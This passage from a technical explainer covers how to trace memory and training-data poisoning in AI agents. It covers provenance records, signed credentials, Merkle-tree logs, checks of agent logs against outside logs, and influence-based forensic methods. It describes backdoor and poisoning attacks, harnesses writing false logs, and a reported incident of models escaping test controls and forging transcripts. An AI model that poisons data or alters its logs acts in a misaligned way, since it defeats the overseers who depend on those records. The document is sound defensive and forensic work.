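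No automatic method in that test could remove a poisoned instruction from an otherwise genuine memory without destroying the useful part. For example, a note might correctly record Northside's address but falsely state that its quotes need no inspection. *memorywire* quarantines such entries for human review, and the reviewer could then keep the address and remove the false rule.

An operator can only repair the descendants it has found. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) cites earlier work that reports content left behind by incomplete deletion and describes verified forgetting as an unsolved problem. The insurer could show that it had quarantined every known descendant, but it could not prove that no others remained.

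*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* also argues that users, operators and auditors should be able to challenge the state of a memory and reopen a repair. Northside might use this to dispute a quarantine that removed accurate notes about its work, or to show that a claimant invented the approval without Northside's knowledge.

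## Records of where data came from and what agents did

To quarantine a false note and everything derived from it, the insurer needs a record of what each agent read and wrote. If Northside disputes the quarantine, the insurer also has to show that nobody has altered that record. It must prepare for both in advance, because it can rarely reconstruct missing information afterwards.

### What a poisoning investigation needs

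Suppose the repair quote with the false line about Northside arrives in January as a photograph. The vision agent describes it in a caption, and the notes agent turns the caption into a note. In July the approval agent retrieves the note and pays Northside €2,400 without a second inspection. An investigator could use these fields to trace the payment back to the photograph.

| Field | Example | Use in an investigation |
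|---|---|---|
| Hash of the original file | Hash of the photograph as uploaded | Confirm that a surviving copy is the file the insurer received |
| Supplier | The claimant's account | Find other files from the same source |
| Time of entry | 14 January, 10:02 | Rule out the file as a cause of earlier decisions |
| Conversions | Photograph to caption, caption to embedding, caption to note | Follow the false statement back to the photograph |
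| Retrieved items and ranks | The note, first of five items | See what the approval agent read |
| Parents of each memory entry | The caption, and anything else the notes agent had read | Find the note's origin and its descendants |
| Model version | The exact version behind each agent | Rerun the claim under the original conditions |
| Output | The approval agent's decision and stated reasons | Compare the decision with the rerun |
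| Action | Payment of €2,400 to Northside | Match the decision to the bank's records |

A hash is a short number that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash for a file of any size. Identical files have the same hash, changing one pixel of an image produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to create two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

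The ranks matter in a counterfactual test, in which the investigator removes the note and reruns the search. The item that was sixth then moves into the results and might change the decision for reasons unrelated to the note. It would therefore help to log a few items ranked just below the cutoff.

### How a photograph loses its source

When the photograph arrives, the upload system stores it with the claimant's account. Each later step creates a new item, and ordinary software records which program created it.

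| Item | Author on record | Record with a link to its source |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Claimant | Claimant |
| Caption | Vision agent | Vision agent, from the photograph |
| Embedding | Search software | Search software, from the caption |
| Note | Notes agent | Notes agent, from the caption |

Everything in the middle column is true, but an investigator who starts from the note can trace it back only to the insurer's own agent, not to the claimant.

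Hashes alone cannot restore the connection between the photograph and the caption, because their hashes are unrelated. The software has to save the link during the conversion by recording the hash of every input, the hash of the output and the version of the model it used. If the notes agent had read three captions before writing the note, the record should list all three as parents. Finding which caption caused the false statement then takes a further test.

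Resizing a photograph or saving it in another format changes its hash, so the insurer should keep the uploaded file untouched and record the new copy as a conversion. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, explains that two systems can save a text record of the same event as different strings of bytes, for example with its fields in a different order, and so calculate different hashes. The systems need to agree on one exact format before hashing.

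The insurer also has to keep the files themselves for as long as a dispute could arise. An investigator who has only a hash can confirm that somebody else's copy matches the original, but cannot recover a photograph that the insurer has deleted.

### Signed origin records for media, datasets and models

A supplier can digitally sign a file before sending it to the insurer, as evidence of where the file came from. To sign it, the supplier calculates the file's hash and processes the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file.

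The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for origin records called Content Credentials. A credential is a signed list of statements about a file, such as which camera produced it, when, and how it was edited. It also contains a hash that ties the statements to the file. An editing program can add its own signed list that refers to the earlier one, so the records form a history of the file.

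A credential signed by the camera could help against the false-memory attack by Bouzidi and colleagues, in which someone alters a photograph between the user's camera and the agent. The altered pixels would no longer match the signed hash. But the attacker could remove the credential, and many genuine photographs have none. Leica released the first camera with built-in credentials in 2023, and Google added them to photographs from its Pixel 10 phones in 2025, but a claimant with an older phone cannot supply one. Websites and messaging apps also often discard credentials when they compress images. A missing credential is therefore weak evidence of tampering unless the insurer accepts photographs only through an app that signs them.

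Signing systems can also fail. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a user showed that the multiple-exposure function could add a valid credential to an image that had none. Even when signing works correctly, a camera will sign a photograph of a computer screen that shows a dented door, and a garage can sign a picture it has edited. A valid signature identifies the key that signed the file, and so usually the supplier, but it is not evidence that the content is true.

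Publishers of datasets and models can sign a manifest that lists every file with its hash. The buyer recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list. For a dataset of web images, this check would reveal whether somebody had replaced a picture after the publisher compiled the list. The buyer would also reject pictures that a website had harmlessly resized, and so lose some clean data.

In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its tool for signing models. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* recommends checks between models, retrievers and tools, including hashes and signatures for model files. It mostly lists commercial products and gives no evidence of how well they stop attacks.

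Signing a model would not protect the insurer from a supplier who had hidden dormant poison in it, because the supplier would sign the poisoned version. But once the harm appeared, the signature would make it hard for the supplier to deny having delivered that exact model.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Both the content and the order of a log's entries need protection. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the one before it. If someone changes entry 3, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 4. But an auditor may have to work through thousands of entries to check that one belongs to a long chain.

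A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter. Suppose the log has four events:

1. The insurer receives the photograph.
2. The vision agent writes the caption.
3. The notes agent saves the note.
4. The approval agent pays.

The software hashes each event to get *h*₁ to *h*₄, then hashes the results in pairs until one remains, called the root:

*h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁ ∥ *h*₂)

*h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃ ∥ *h*₄)

root = *H*(*h*₁₂ ∥ *h*₃₄).

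Here *H* is the hash function and ∥ means joining two values end to end. Suppose Northside's lawyer has the root and a copy of event 3. To prove that event 3 was in the log, the insurer supplies two other hashes, *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The lawyer calculates *h*₃ from the event, combines it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, and combines that with *h*₁₂. If the result equals the root, event 3 was in the log. The lawyer doesn't need to see the other three events, which might contain a customer's private details.

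Doubling the number of events adds only one hash to the proof. With a million events, the proof needs about 20 hashes, because log₂(1,000,000) is 19.9. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

Suppose an employee wants to hide the missing inspection and changes event 3 to "Northside: second inspection needed". This changes *h*₃, and therefore *h*₃₄ and the root, so the lawyer's check against the original root fails.

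The employee could also rebuild the whole tree and present the new root as the original. Every calculation in the new tree would be correct, so nobody could detect the change from the log alone. To detect it, someone outside the insurer must already hold the old root as a checkpoint. The insurer would need to send out checkpoints regularly, because it could still rewrite anything added since the last one. Outside checkpoints also help expose an operator who shows one version of the log to Northside and another to a regulator.

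Agents, as well as the people who run them, might alter a system's log. Brömme cites an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped the controls on a security test. The investigators documented attempts to forge, edit or delete parts of the transcripts.

### Two recorders and what they cost

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined hash chains, Merkle trees and outside checkpoints in one system. It intercepts each tool call and records eight kinds of information:

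- the action that the model proposed
- the results of any policy checks
- any human approval
- the command that ran
- its effects
- the sources that the agent had retrieved, with their hashes
- the versions of the agent's code and tools
- the agent that delegated the task, if there was one.

The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it. An investigator could therefore miss useful evidence, such as the citations of planted documents that Ahad and colleagues found in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning.

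The recorder groups events into batches and builds a Merkle tree for each. It then links the root of batch *t*, called *M*ₜ, to the previous checkpoint:

*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ∥ *R*ₜ₋₁).

It publishes each checkpoint *R*ₜ on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain. The operator keeps the events themselves in encrypted form and can release the key to a single event, so Northside could read the entries about its own quote without seeing other customers' claims.

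Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of them, but missed changes to the last event because no later event contains its hash. Adding Merkle trees allowed those changes to be detected too. Only published checkpoints detected a second, conflicting version of the log, and they did so at all ten positions. These results follow almost directly from the mathematics, so they mainly confirm that the software works as designed.

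Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. The recorder therefore added about 27 microseconds per event, but the study's abstract gives the total, about 48, as the added time. With 100 events per batch, about one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to close the batch and sign a transaction. At the assumed fees, publishing checkpoints for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. Most of the test events were synthetic, and the five real agent runs contained only 38 events in total.

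Structured records were also easier to search. In a simulated attack, a text search for policy checks in the plain log returned 79 events, of which one was relevant. A search of the structured field returned only that event. The researchers planted the failure and wrote the queries themselves, so investigators of real incidents may see a smaller benefit.

Actions that bypass the recorder don't appear in the log, and the log doesn't show when an event is missing from a batch. If an attacker takes over the computer, entries written afterwards may be false. The operator can also delay checkpoints or lose the encrypted events, which can't be recovered from the hashes on the blockchain.

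*Right to History* describes PunkGo, a recorder for agents that run on a person's own computer. Agents submit their actions to a central program, which checks their permissions, writes the log and returns a receipt. PunkGo follows the Merkle-tree rules of Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for websites' security certificates. As those rules require, it adds one prefix to events and a different one to pairs of hashes before hashing them, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an event.

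In one test, changing the third of five events directly in PunkGo's database caused the proof against the original root to fail. In a log of 10,000 events, a proof contained 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. It took 19 milliseconds to produce because the current software loads every hash first. Recording an action took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, including the permission check and the database write, and the system handled about 400 actions per second.

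PunkGo does not protect the log from someone with administrator access, who could stop the program and rebuild the tree. In the claims system, some of the insurer's staff would have that access. PunkGo also records what agents report, which may differ from what they did. An agent runs a command itself and then submits hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks the format of the hashes, but not whether they refer to real files.

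*Right to History* promises a complete record only of actions that agents submit, have permission to take, and have enough computing budget left to perform. The log omits refused actions, so an investigator could not tell from it that a poisoned agent had first tried several forbidden payments.

### Draft standards for agent records

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a draft, which expires after six months unless its authors update or replace it. Several drafts from 2026 deal with agent records, but they are still works in progress.

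An IETF working group adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), and in September replaced it with a version known as AIMS. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that AIMS requires tamper-evident records, but that its seven minimum fields omit details such as the recipient of an email. A log with only those fields might show that an approval agent made a payment, but not who received it.

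*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format with 11 mandatory fields, including the agent's identity and version, the action, its outcome and the hash of the previous record. The model's identity, the hashes of inputs and outputs, and the signature are optional in the March version, which Sharif revised in August. The March format also starts a new hash chain for each session, and each record's parent is the record before it. This is a poor fit for memory poisoning because the format has no set link from the July payment to the January session that created the note. Someone could also delete a whole session without breaking any other session's chain.

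In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose that users, agents and outside services each write their own records, linked by a shared identifier. The records cover conversations, actions, delegations and changes in permissions. A service would record the request it received, and an auditor could compare that record with the agent's. They recommend a separate audit store because a third party need not accept an agent's own records as proof. Their design does not solve the problem of a service that refuses to keep records, or of operators who all collude.

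Two other drafts cover narrower parts of the problem. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) assigns the records to an independent custodian. Its April version expired in October. *Verifiable ACRs* (IETF, 2026) covers signed records of agent conversations, and its February version expired in August.

The two recorders and Sharif's March format cover only some of the fields that a poisoning investigation needs.

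| Field | Bindschaedler and colleagues | *Right to History* | Sharif |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the original file | Hashes of retrieved sources | Hash of a command's input | Optional hash of the input |
| Supplier | No set field | No set field | No set field |
| Conversions | References to earlier tool outputs | No set field | No set field |
| Retrieved items and ranks | Items, but no ranks | No set field | No set field |
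| Parents of memory entries | No set field | No set field | No set field |
| Model version | Agent code and tools only | No set field | Optional |
| Output | Yes | Hash of a command's output | Optional hash |
| Action | Yes | Yes | Tool name and hash of its parameters |

An operator could record the missing details in a general-purpose field, but auditors could not rely on finding them there. The most serious gap for tracing poisoning is the lack of a set field for the supplier. Even if the insurer adopted one of these formats in full, it might still be unable to connect the note to the claimant.

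### Why an unaltered log can be incomplete

Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints can show that a log has not been altered, but not that it is complete. Zhao examines how this affects broad claims such as "a person approves every external email". To make such a claim auditable, its author must specify four things before anyone reads the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

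The insurer might claim that its approval agent made every July payment above €1,000 only after a second inspection, as version 3 of its payment policy requires. To check this, an auditor would compare the agent's log with the inspectors' own log and the bank's list of payments.

| What the auditor finds | Verdict |
|---|---|
| One payment has no inspection, and the inspectors' log is complete | Contradicted |
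| The bank's list is complete, and every payment on it followed an inspection | Supported |
| All surviving records comply, but the inspectors' log for 9 July is missing | Undecidable |

When a claim cannot be decided, the auditor names the missing record instead of assuming that the insurer broke the rule. Laws that require logging do not necessarily settle it either, because they may not specify which records would be enough.

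The main proof compares two possible histories. In the first, the agent made two payments in July, both after an inspection, and logged them. In the second, it also made a third payment without an inspection and did not log it. The log is identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

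The auditor needs a record written by someone else, such as the bank, in which the third payment would have appeared. The payment was never in the log, so signing the log or keeping an outside checkpoint of it does not help.

The insurer needs evidence about every payment to support its claim that all of them were inspected, because a single uninspected payment can contradict it. Attribution often depends on a similar unstated claim that the records are complete. To show that the false note came only from the claimant's photograph, the insurer would need to show that its log contains everything the notes agent read before writing the note.

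Even a second record may not settle what happened. In one of Zhao's teaching examples, an agent's signed log lists three emails, but the mail gateway lists four from the same account. The auditor cannot tell from these records who sent the fourth email. The agent might have sent it outside its normal path, the log might have lost an entry, or a person might have used the account.

Zhao's proofs assume that the outside records are accurate and that the operator may leave out actions but never invents them. A dishonest operator could also invent actions.

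### Comparing an agent's log with an outside log

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies the software that runs an agent, calls its tools and writes its log. In the experiment that Zhao cites, the researchers added a hash chain to the log of one such program, the coding tool aider, and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never written. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the log after aider wrote it.

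The researchers found all 28 by comparing aider's log with a separate log kept by a program outside aider's control. That program had copied every message between aider and the model and recorded which processes ran and which files changed. An entry found only in the outside log pointed to an omission, while one found only in aider's log pointed to an invention or alteration.

This was an easy test, because the researchers knew what was false. They followed it with harder ones.

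| Test | False records found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen logs in five formats | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with exceptions added later |
| Runs with a new model, all rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 by the check for inventions and alterations |
| A model that knew the rules tried to evade them | 65 of 100 | Not measured |

The second row is the strongest evidence because the researchers could not adjust their rules to fit the results. In the third test, the 35 invented entries that the check missed all reused a genuine sentence from the log. The researchers then let each sentence in the outside log support only one entry, and the revised check caught all 50 attempts in the second round. It also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from one program.

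The comparison also uncovered a real fault in SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent that accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several together, SWE-agent rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. Its logs lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with the new model, although nobody had tampered with them. The check for omissions flagged 15 logs in that set, so it may have missed some of the affected runs.

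Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second log. Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 logs and asked people and models to judge whether logs had been altered. By majority vote, the human readers identified 37% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals. One model identified 85% of the altered logs but also flagged 42% of the originals. Yet three models that read unaltered logs named the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs. An investigator might therefore find a log clear and useful without noticing that part of it is false.

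The outside log also has to cover the point where the tampering happens. In another experiment, the researchers changed a failed software test to a pass before the result reached either the model or the agent's log, so the copied messages contained the same false result. The separate record of processes exposed the change in all 11 runs in which the software test had failed. Similarly, an outside log of the vision agent's inputs would not reveal that someone had altered a photograph before it arrived.

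In these tests, the operator kept the outside log and could have rewritten it. The researchers therefore retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the log exactly. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Their experiments covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the method still needs testing on images and on memories that last for months.

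In the claims system, the approval agent's request to its model would include the retrieved note. The model provider's copy of that request could show that the agent read the note in July, even if the insurer's log left it out. That copy would be less reliable evidence if the provider were also a suspect, for example because its model might contain a backdoor. It also would not show who supplied the note in January. To record that, the insurer could give each claimant or garage a signed receipt with the hash and upload time of each file they submit. A supplier could then prove which file the insurer had received, even if the insurer later replaced it or left it out of the log.

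## Tracing an output to training examples and their suppliers

A signed receipt can show that a garage supplied a photograph, but not that the photograph affected what a model later did. Suppose the insurer fine-tunes its vision model on 100,000 past photographs from 40 garages, and the model then describes a dent from a shopping trolley as hail damage. That session's log would list the retrieved notes but none of the training photographs, because each had only shifted the model's parameters slightly, months earlier. The insurer has to work out which photographs caused the error before it can look up who supplied them in its records.

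The most direct test is to retrain the model without one photograph and compare the results:

effect of removing *k* = *B*(*q*; *θ*₋ₖ) − *B*(*q*; *θ*).

Here *q* is the photograph the model misread, *θ* is the model's parameters, and *θ*₋ₖ is its parameters after retraining without photograph *k*. *B* measures the behaviour under investigation, such as the model's score for "hail damage". A negative result means photograph *k* supported the error. At one hour per run, retraining once for each of the 100,000 photographs would take more than 11 years. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) gives the computation retraining requires as the reason for estimating the effect instead.

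### The influence-function estimate

An influence function estimates what would happen if one training example had slightly more weight. The method comes from statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to machine-learning models in 2017. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, write the estimate as

*I*(*z*ᵢ → *z*\*) = −*g*\*ᵀ *C*⁻¹ *g*ᵢ.

Here, *z*ᵢ is the training example, and *z*\* is the input and output under investigation. *I* is the estimated change in the model's loss on that output for each unit of extra weight on *z*ᵢ. The loss is low when the model gives an output a high probability, so a negative *I* means the example made the harmful output more likely.

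The gradient *g*ᵢ lists how the loss on the training example changes with each parameter, and *g*\* does the same for the harmful output. The matrix *C* describes the curvature of the training loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the parameters change. Its inverse, *C*⁻¹, converts the training example's gradient into an estimated change in the parameters. In a model with one parameter, if *g*ᵢ = 3, *g*\* = 2 and *C* = 6, the influence is −1. If *C* were 60, because the rest of the data constrained the parameter more tightly, the influence would be −0.1.

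*C* has a row and a column for every parameter. Yao and colleagues calculated influence over about 600 million parameters, so the full matrix would have had 3.6 × 10¹⁷ entries. They instead used EK-FAC, an approximation that treats each layer separately and stores its curvature compactly.

### What the estimate loses

The estimate describes a small change in an example's weight and becomes less reliable for larger changes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (*Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, 2026) tested this on small pictures of clothing, using a simple model whose true response they could calculate. As they made the change larger, the estimated ranking of examples agreed less with the true one. This is a particular problem for tracing suppliers, because removing a garage's 5,000 photographs is a much larger change than removing one.

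*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) reports that standard influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing examples, especially when a model has at least as many parameters as training examples. A vision model with two billion parameters, fine-tuned on 100,000 photographs, far exceeds that threshold. For large language models, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of deleting or reweighting examples.

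Even an exact calculation can rank training examples differently depending on which effect it measures and how the examples are changed. In the clothing experiments, the ranking by effect on the model's loss differed from the ranking by effect on the score for one answer. Removing an example and giving it more weight also led to different rankings. An insurer that tried several versions could choose the one that pointed to a garage it already suspected. To prevent this, it could record which behaviour it will measure, how it will change the examples and which training procedure it will use before it calculates any scores.

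### Influence in vision-language models

Yao and colleagues developed MOSAIC, which traces a vision-language model's output to training examples and then to phrases and image regions within them. It adds a component called a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the model's internal state as a small number of active features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as "bottle". MOSAIC calculates how much of an example's influence passes through each feature at each word or image patch:

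*A* = −*r* × ∂*P*/∂*r*.

Here *r* is the feature's strength at that position, and *P* is the product *g*\*ᵀ *C*⁻¹ *g*ᵢ from the influence formula. Summing *A* over a region gives that region's contribution. In the claims system, this might show whether a photograph's influence came from the dent or from a garage sign in the background.

The researchers tested MOSAIC on two models of roughly two billion parameters, using captioning, chest X-rays and questions about images. On one benchmark, removing the 256 most influential features changed 38.3% of a model's answers, compared with 8.3% for the 256 most active features. This is good evidence that the features affect the answers, but weaker evidence about the training examples, because the researchers did not check the influence scores by retraining without those examples. They also did not test the method on poisoned data.

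When they removed the image and recalculated influence from the text alone, training examples that had ranked high tended to rank low. Across six combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from −0.797 to −0.564. This is their most useful result for an investigator. If the insurer had kept the July question but deleted the photograph, it could trace the error to the wrong training examples.

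### Two forensic methods from 2022

Poison forensics begins with a known harmful output and searches the training data for its cause. Shawn Shan and colleagues published an early method, called Poison Forensics, in 2022. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, describe how it works:

1. Group the suspected training examples by their gradients.
2. Adjust the model so that it approximately forgets one group.
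3. If the harmful output remains, clear that group.
4. Repeat with the remaining examples until no more groups can be cleared.

Poison Forensics treats the training examples left at the end as the suspected poison. It avoids retraining the model without each group of examples by adjusting the model to imitate forgetting them, so the result depends on how closely the adjustment matches real forgetting. When other researchers later applied the method to code-completion models, it missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned examples, depending on the attack.

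The other method, Gradient Aggregated Similarity (GAS), corrects a bias in influence scores. A model that has learned an example well has a low loss on it, and usually a small gradient. Poisoned examples can therefore receive low scores because the attack worked. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, address this by dividing out the length of each gradient. GAS adds up the results over several saved versions of the model:

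score(*z*, *z*\*) = Σ *η*ₜ × (*g*ₜ · *g*ₜ\*) / (‖*g*ₜ‖ ‖*g*ₜ\*‖).

At saved version *t*, *g*ₜ is the gradient for the training example, *g*ₜ\* is the gradient for the harmful output, and *η*ₜ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The double bars mean length, so the fraction measures only how closely the two gradients point in the same direction.

Suppose *g*ₜ\* has length 1. A poisoned photograph's gradient points in the same direction but has length 0.01, while a clean photograph's gradient has length 1 and a directional similarity of 0.05. Renormalisation raises the poisoned photograph's score from 0.01 to 1 and leaves the clean one's at 0.05. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that renormalisation often improved influence estimates by a factor of ten or more. GAS takes less computation because it leaves out the curvature matrix, but it measures alignment during training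 and does not predict the effect of retraining.

### Tracing backdoored code without gradients

Many developers do not store gradients or intermediate versions of a model. For these cases, *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) proposes CodeTracer, which traces unsafe code suggestions to poisoned fine-tuning files. It needs only the fine-tuning files, the user's prompt and the model's output.

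CodeTracer first has a separate language model describe the unsafe behaviour in a structured "fingerprint", which includes the suspicious piece of code. A code encoder then compares that piece with every function in the fine-tuning files and selects the 500 most similar files. Finally, the language model reads each selected file and judges whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour. This can identify files that use different variable names or otherwise disguise the same operation.

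In the main tests, most attacks used 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. Across eight attacks and three kinds of vulnerability, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files on average. Each trace took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. After the researchers removed the traced files, the attack success rate was 3% or lower.

CodeTracer did much better than the ten other forensic methods it was compared with. But nine of those methods were for tracing retrieved text or failures in agent systems, so the comparison provides little evidence about other ways to trace training data.

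Most of the files CodeTracer flags can be clean even when its reported false-positive rate is 0.00. In one test, it wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, a rate that rounds to zero. It also flagged nearly all of the 20 poisoned files, so only about a third of the flagged files were poisoned. If each flagged file came from a different developer, about two out of three accusations would be false.

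CodeTracer searches for training files that resemble the harmful output, but resemblance does not prove that a file caused it. An honest programmer might have accidentally written the same security flaw that the attacker planted. Removing all the flagged files can show that the cause was among them, but not that each file contributed. The same approach might work for photographs, for example by searching for trolley dents described as hail damage, but Gao, Quan and colleagues tested it only on code.

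### From example scores to suppliers

To score a garage, the insurer has to combine the scores of its photographs. Suppose a positive score means that a photograph supported the error. Garage A supplied 10,000 photographs that score 0.001 each, and garage B supplied 50 that score 0.1 each. The last column shows what happens if B also supplies 9,950 harmless photographs that score zero.

| Rule | Garage A | Garage B | Garage B with harmless photographs added |
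|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| Mean of the 32 highest scores | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When the effects of each garage's photographs are summed, garage A contributed most to the error. Summing is the right rule if the insurer wants to know what would have happened without any of a garage's data, provided that the effects of individual photographs add up. They may not, because an attack depends on the combined influence of its poisoned examples, as Li, Xiao and colleagues point out. Removing some of them may change little if the rest are enough for the attack to work.

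Garage B is the main suspect if suppliers are compared by the mean effect of their photographs. The justification for using the mean is that a small set of poisoned photographs can succeed only if each one has a strong effect, while a large honest supplier can accumulate a high total from many photographs with weak effects. But B can bring its mean below A's by adding harmless photographs.

Rose and colleagues avoid this problem in their system, UTrace, by averaging only each supplier's highest GAS scores. Using the top 32 worked well for several attacks on small images. However, this rule is biased against large suppliers, which have more chances of a high score by accident. If one honest photograph in 200 scored 0.1, a garage with 10,000 photographs would have about 50 with that score, enough to match B's result. The insurer should therefore compare each garage with honest suppliers of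 a similar size.

UTrace is for suppliers who train a shared model without revealing their data. Each supplier splits its data into encrypted shares, and several servers calculate the result without seeing the original data. UTrace reports one score per supplier because scores for individual records could reveal private information. During training, it saves compressed gradients from the model's last layers, so it can trace an error even if the suppliers have since deleted their data.

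This protection takes a lot of time. Preparing the gradients for a small image classifier, with safeguards against servers that cheat, took 1,372 hours. Each trace then took about three to four minutes on a fast local network, or more than six hours on a simulated long-distance one.

### Separating poison from ordinary influence

Garage A may have a high total only because it supplied most of the genuine hail photographs. The model learned what hail damage looks like from those photographs, and it used what it had learned when it made the mistake.

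Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, found a way to reduce this confusion. In federated learning, participants keep their data and send changes to a shared model, called updates, to a central server. For example, several insurers might train a damage model together without exchanging customers' photographs. The method, FLForensics, calculates a score for each participant *i*:

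*s*ᵢ = −Σ *α*ₜ ∇ℓ(*x*, *y*; *w*ₜ) · *u*ᵢₜ.

The sum runs over the saved training rounds in which the participant took part. The gradient ∇ℓ(*x*, *y*; *w*ₜ) shows how changes to the shared model *w*ₜ would affect its loss on the misread image *x* with the wrong answer *y*. The participant's update is *u*ᵢₜ, and *α*ₜ is the learning rate. A positive score means the participant's updates pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

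FLForensics then calculates a second score, *s*ᵢ′, in the same way, using the same answer *y* but an unrelated image, which can be random noise. An honest insurer with many hail photographs should push the model towards "hail damage" for both images, while a poisoner should do so mainly for the misread one. The method groups participants by their two scores, keeps the groups whose average *s*ᵢ is positive, and flags those with a low ratio of *s*ᵢ′ to *s*ᵢ.

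The tests covered four image datasets and one text dataset, usually with 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. FLForensics classified 95% to 100% of participants correctly across three attacks. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, a version that used only *s*ᵢ wrongly flagged 11% to 13% of the honest participants, while the full method wrongly flagged none.

A serious weakness of the threshold rule is that it flags someone whenever any group has a positive average score. FLForensics sets the threshold at the combined ratio for all the groups it has kept, and at least one group must always be at or below that ratio. In one test where the trigger was too small for the attack to work, FLForensics missed all 20 malicious participants and flagged 10 honest ones. Jia and colleagues therefore suggest checking separately whether an attack caused the error. The insurer would need to do this first, because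 models also confuse trolley dents with hail damage when there has been no attack.

### Poison split or copied between suppliers

Retraining without one supplier at a time can misattribute an attack when several suppliers contributed to it, as can removing one document at a time from an agent's memory. If an attack needs 250 poisoned photographs and garages B and C each supply 300, removing either garage's photographs leaves enough for the attack to work, so neither garage appears responsible. If each supplies 150, removing either garage's photographs stops the attack, so each appears responsible for all of it.

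Rose and colleagues prove a general version of the first problem for an idealised model that can learn the clean and poisoned data perfectly. Removing one of two copies of the poison then leaves the set of best models unchanged. Making the model forget the removed copy more accurately would not help, because it would still learn the same behaviour from the other copy.

A Shapley value addresses this by averaging a supplier's effect over every order in which the suppliers could have joined. In both examples, B and C would each receive half the responsibility. But calculating it exactly for 40 garages would require a model for every combination of them, or about 1.1 trillion models.

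UTrace's scores do not depend on how many copies of an example remain in the data, but splitting the poison among suppliers still makes it harder to identify those responsible. The following results are for CIFAR-10 with ten suppliers, using a threshold that flagged at most 0.1% of honest suppliers.

| Attack | Malicious suppliers caught when one held the poison | Malicious suppliers caught when four shared it |
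|---|---|---|
| BadNets, a visible trigger with false labels | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Subpopulation, false labels on one kind of image | 72.2% | 24.0% |
| Witches' Brew, small pixel changes with correct labels | 50.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent, a backdoor with correct labels | 35.3% | 0.2% |

UTrace always ranked a malicious supplier first in the Witches' Brew tests, even when none of the four passed the threshold. In such a case, an investigator could use the ranking to decide whose data to examine next, but it would not justify an accusation.

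Gradient-based scores also cannot distinguish between suppliers who submit the same example. Suppose an attacker submits a poisoned photograph and caption to the insurer, and an honest garage downloads the same pair from a website and submits it too. The two copies have identical gradients and therefore identical scores. Upload receipts would show which garage submitted the pair first, but not who made it.

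### Access and the strength of the evidence

The methods require different records, and the insurer has to save some of them during training.

| Method | What the investigator needs | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Forensics | Training data and the final model | Small image and text classifiers, code-completion models |
| GAS | Training data and saved versions of the model | Small image and text classifiers |
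| FLForensics | Saved models and participants' updates | Small image and text classifiers |
| UTrace | Saved models and compressed gradients | Small image, text and malware classifiers |
| CodeTracer | Fine-tuning files and the harmful output | Code-completion models |
| MOSAIC | Training data and the model's internals | Two vision-language models, without poison |

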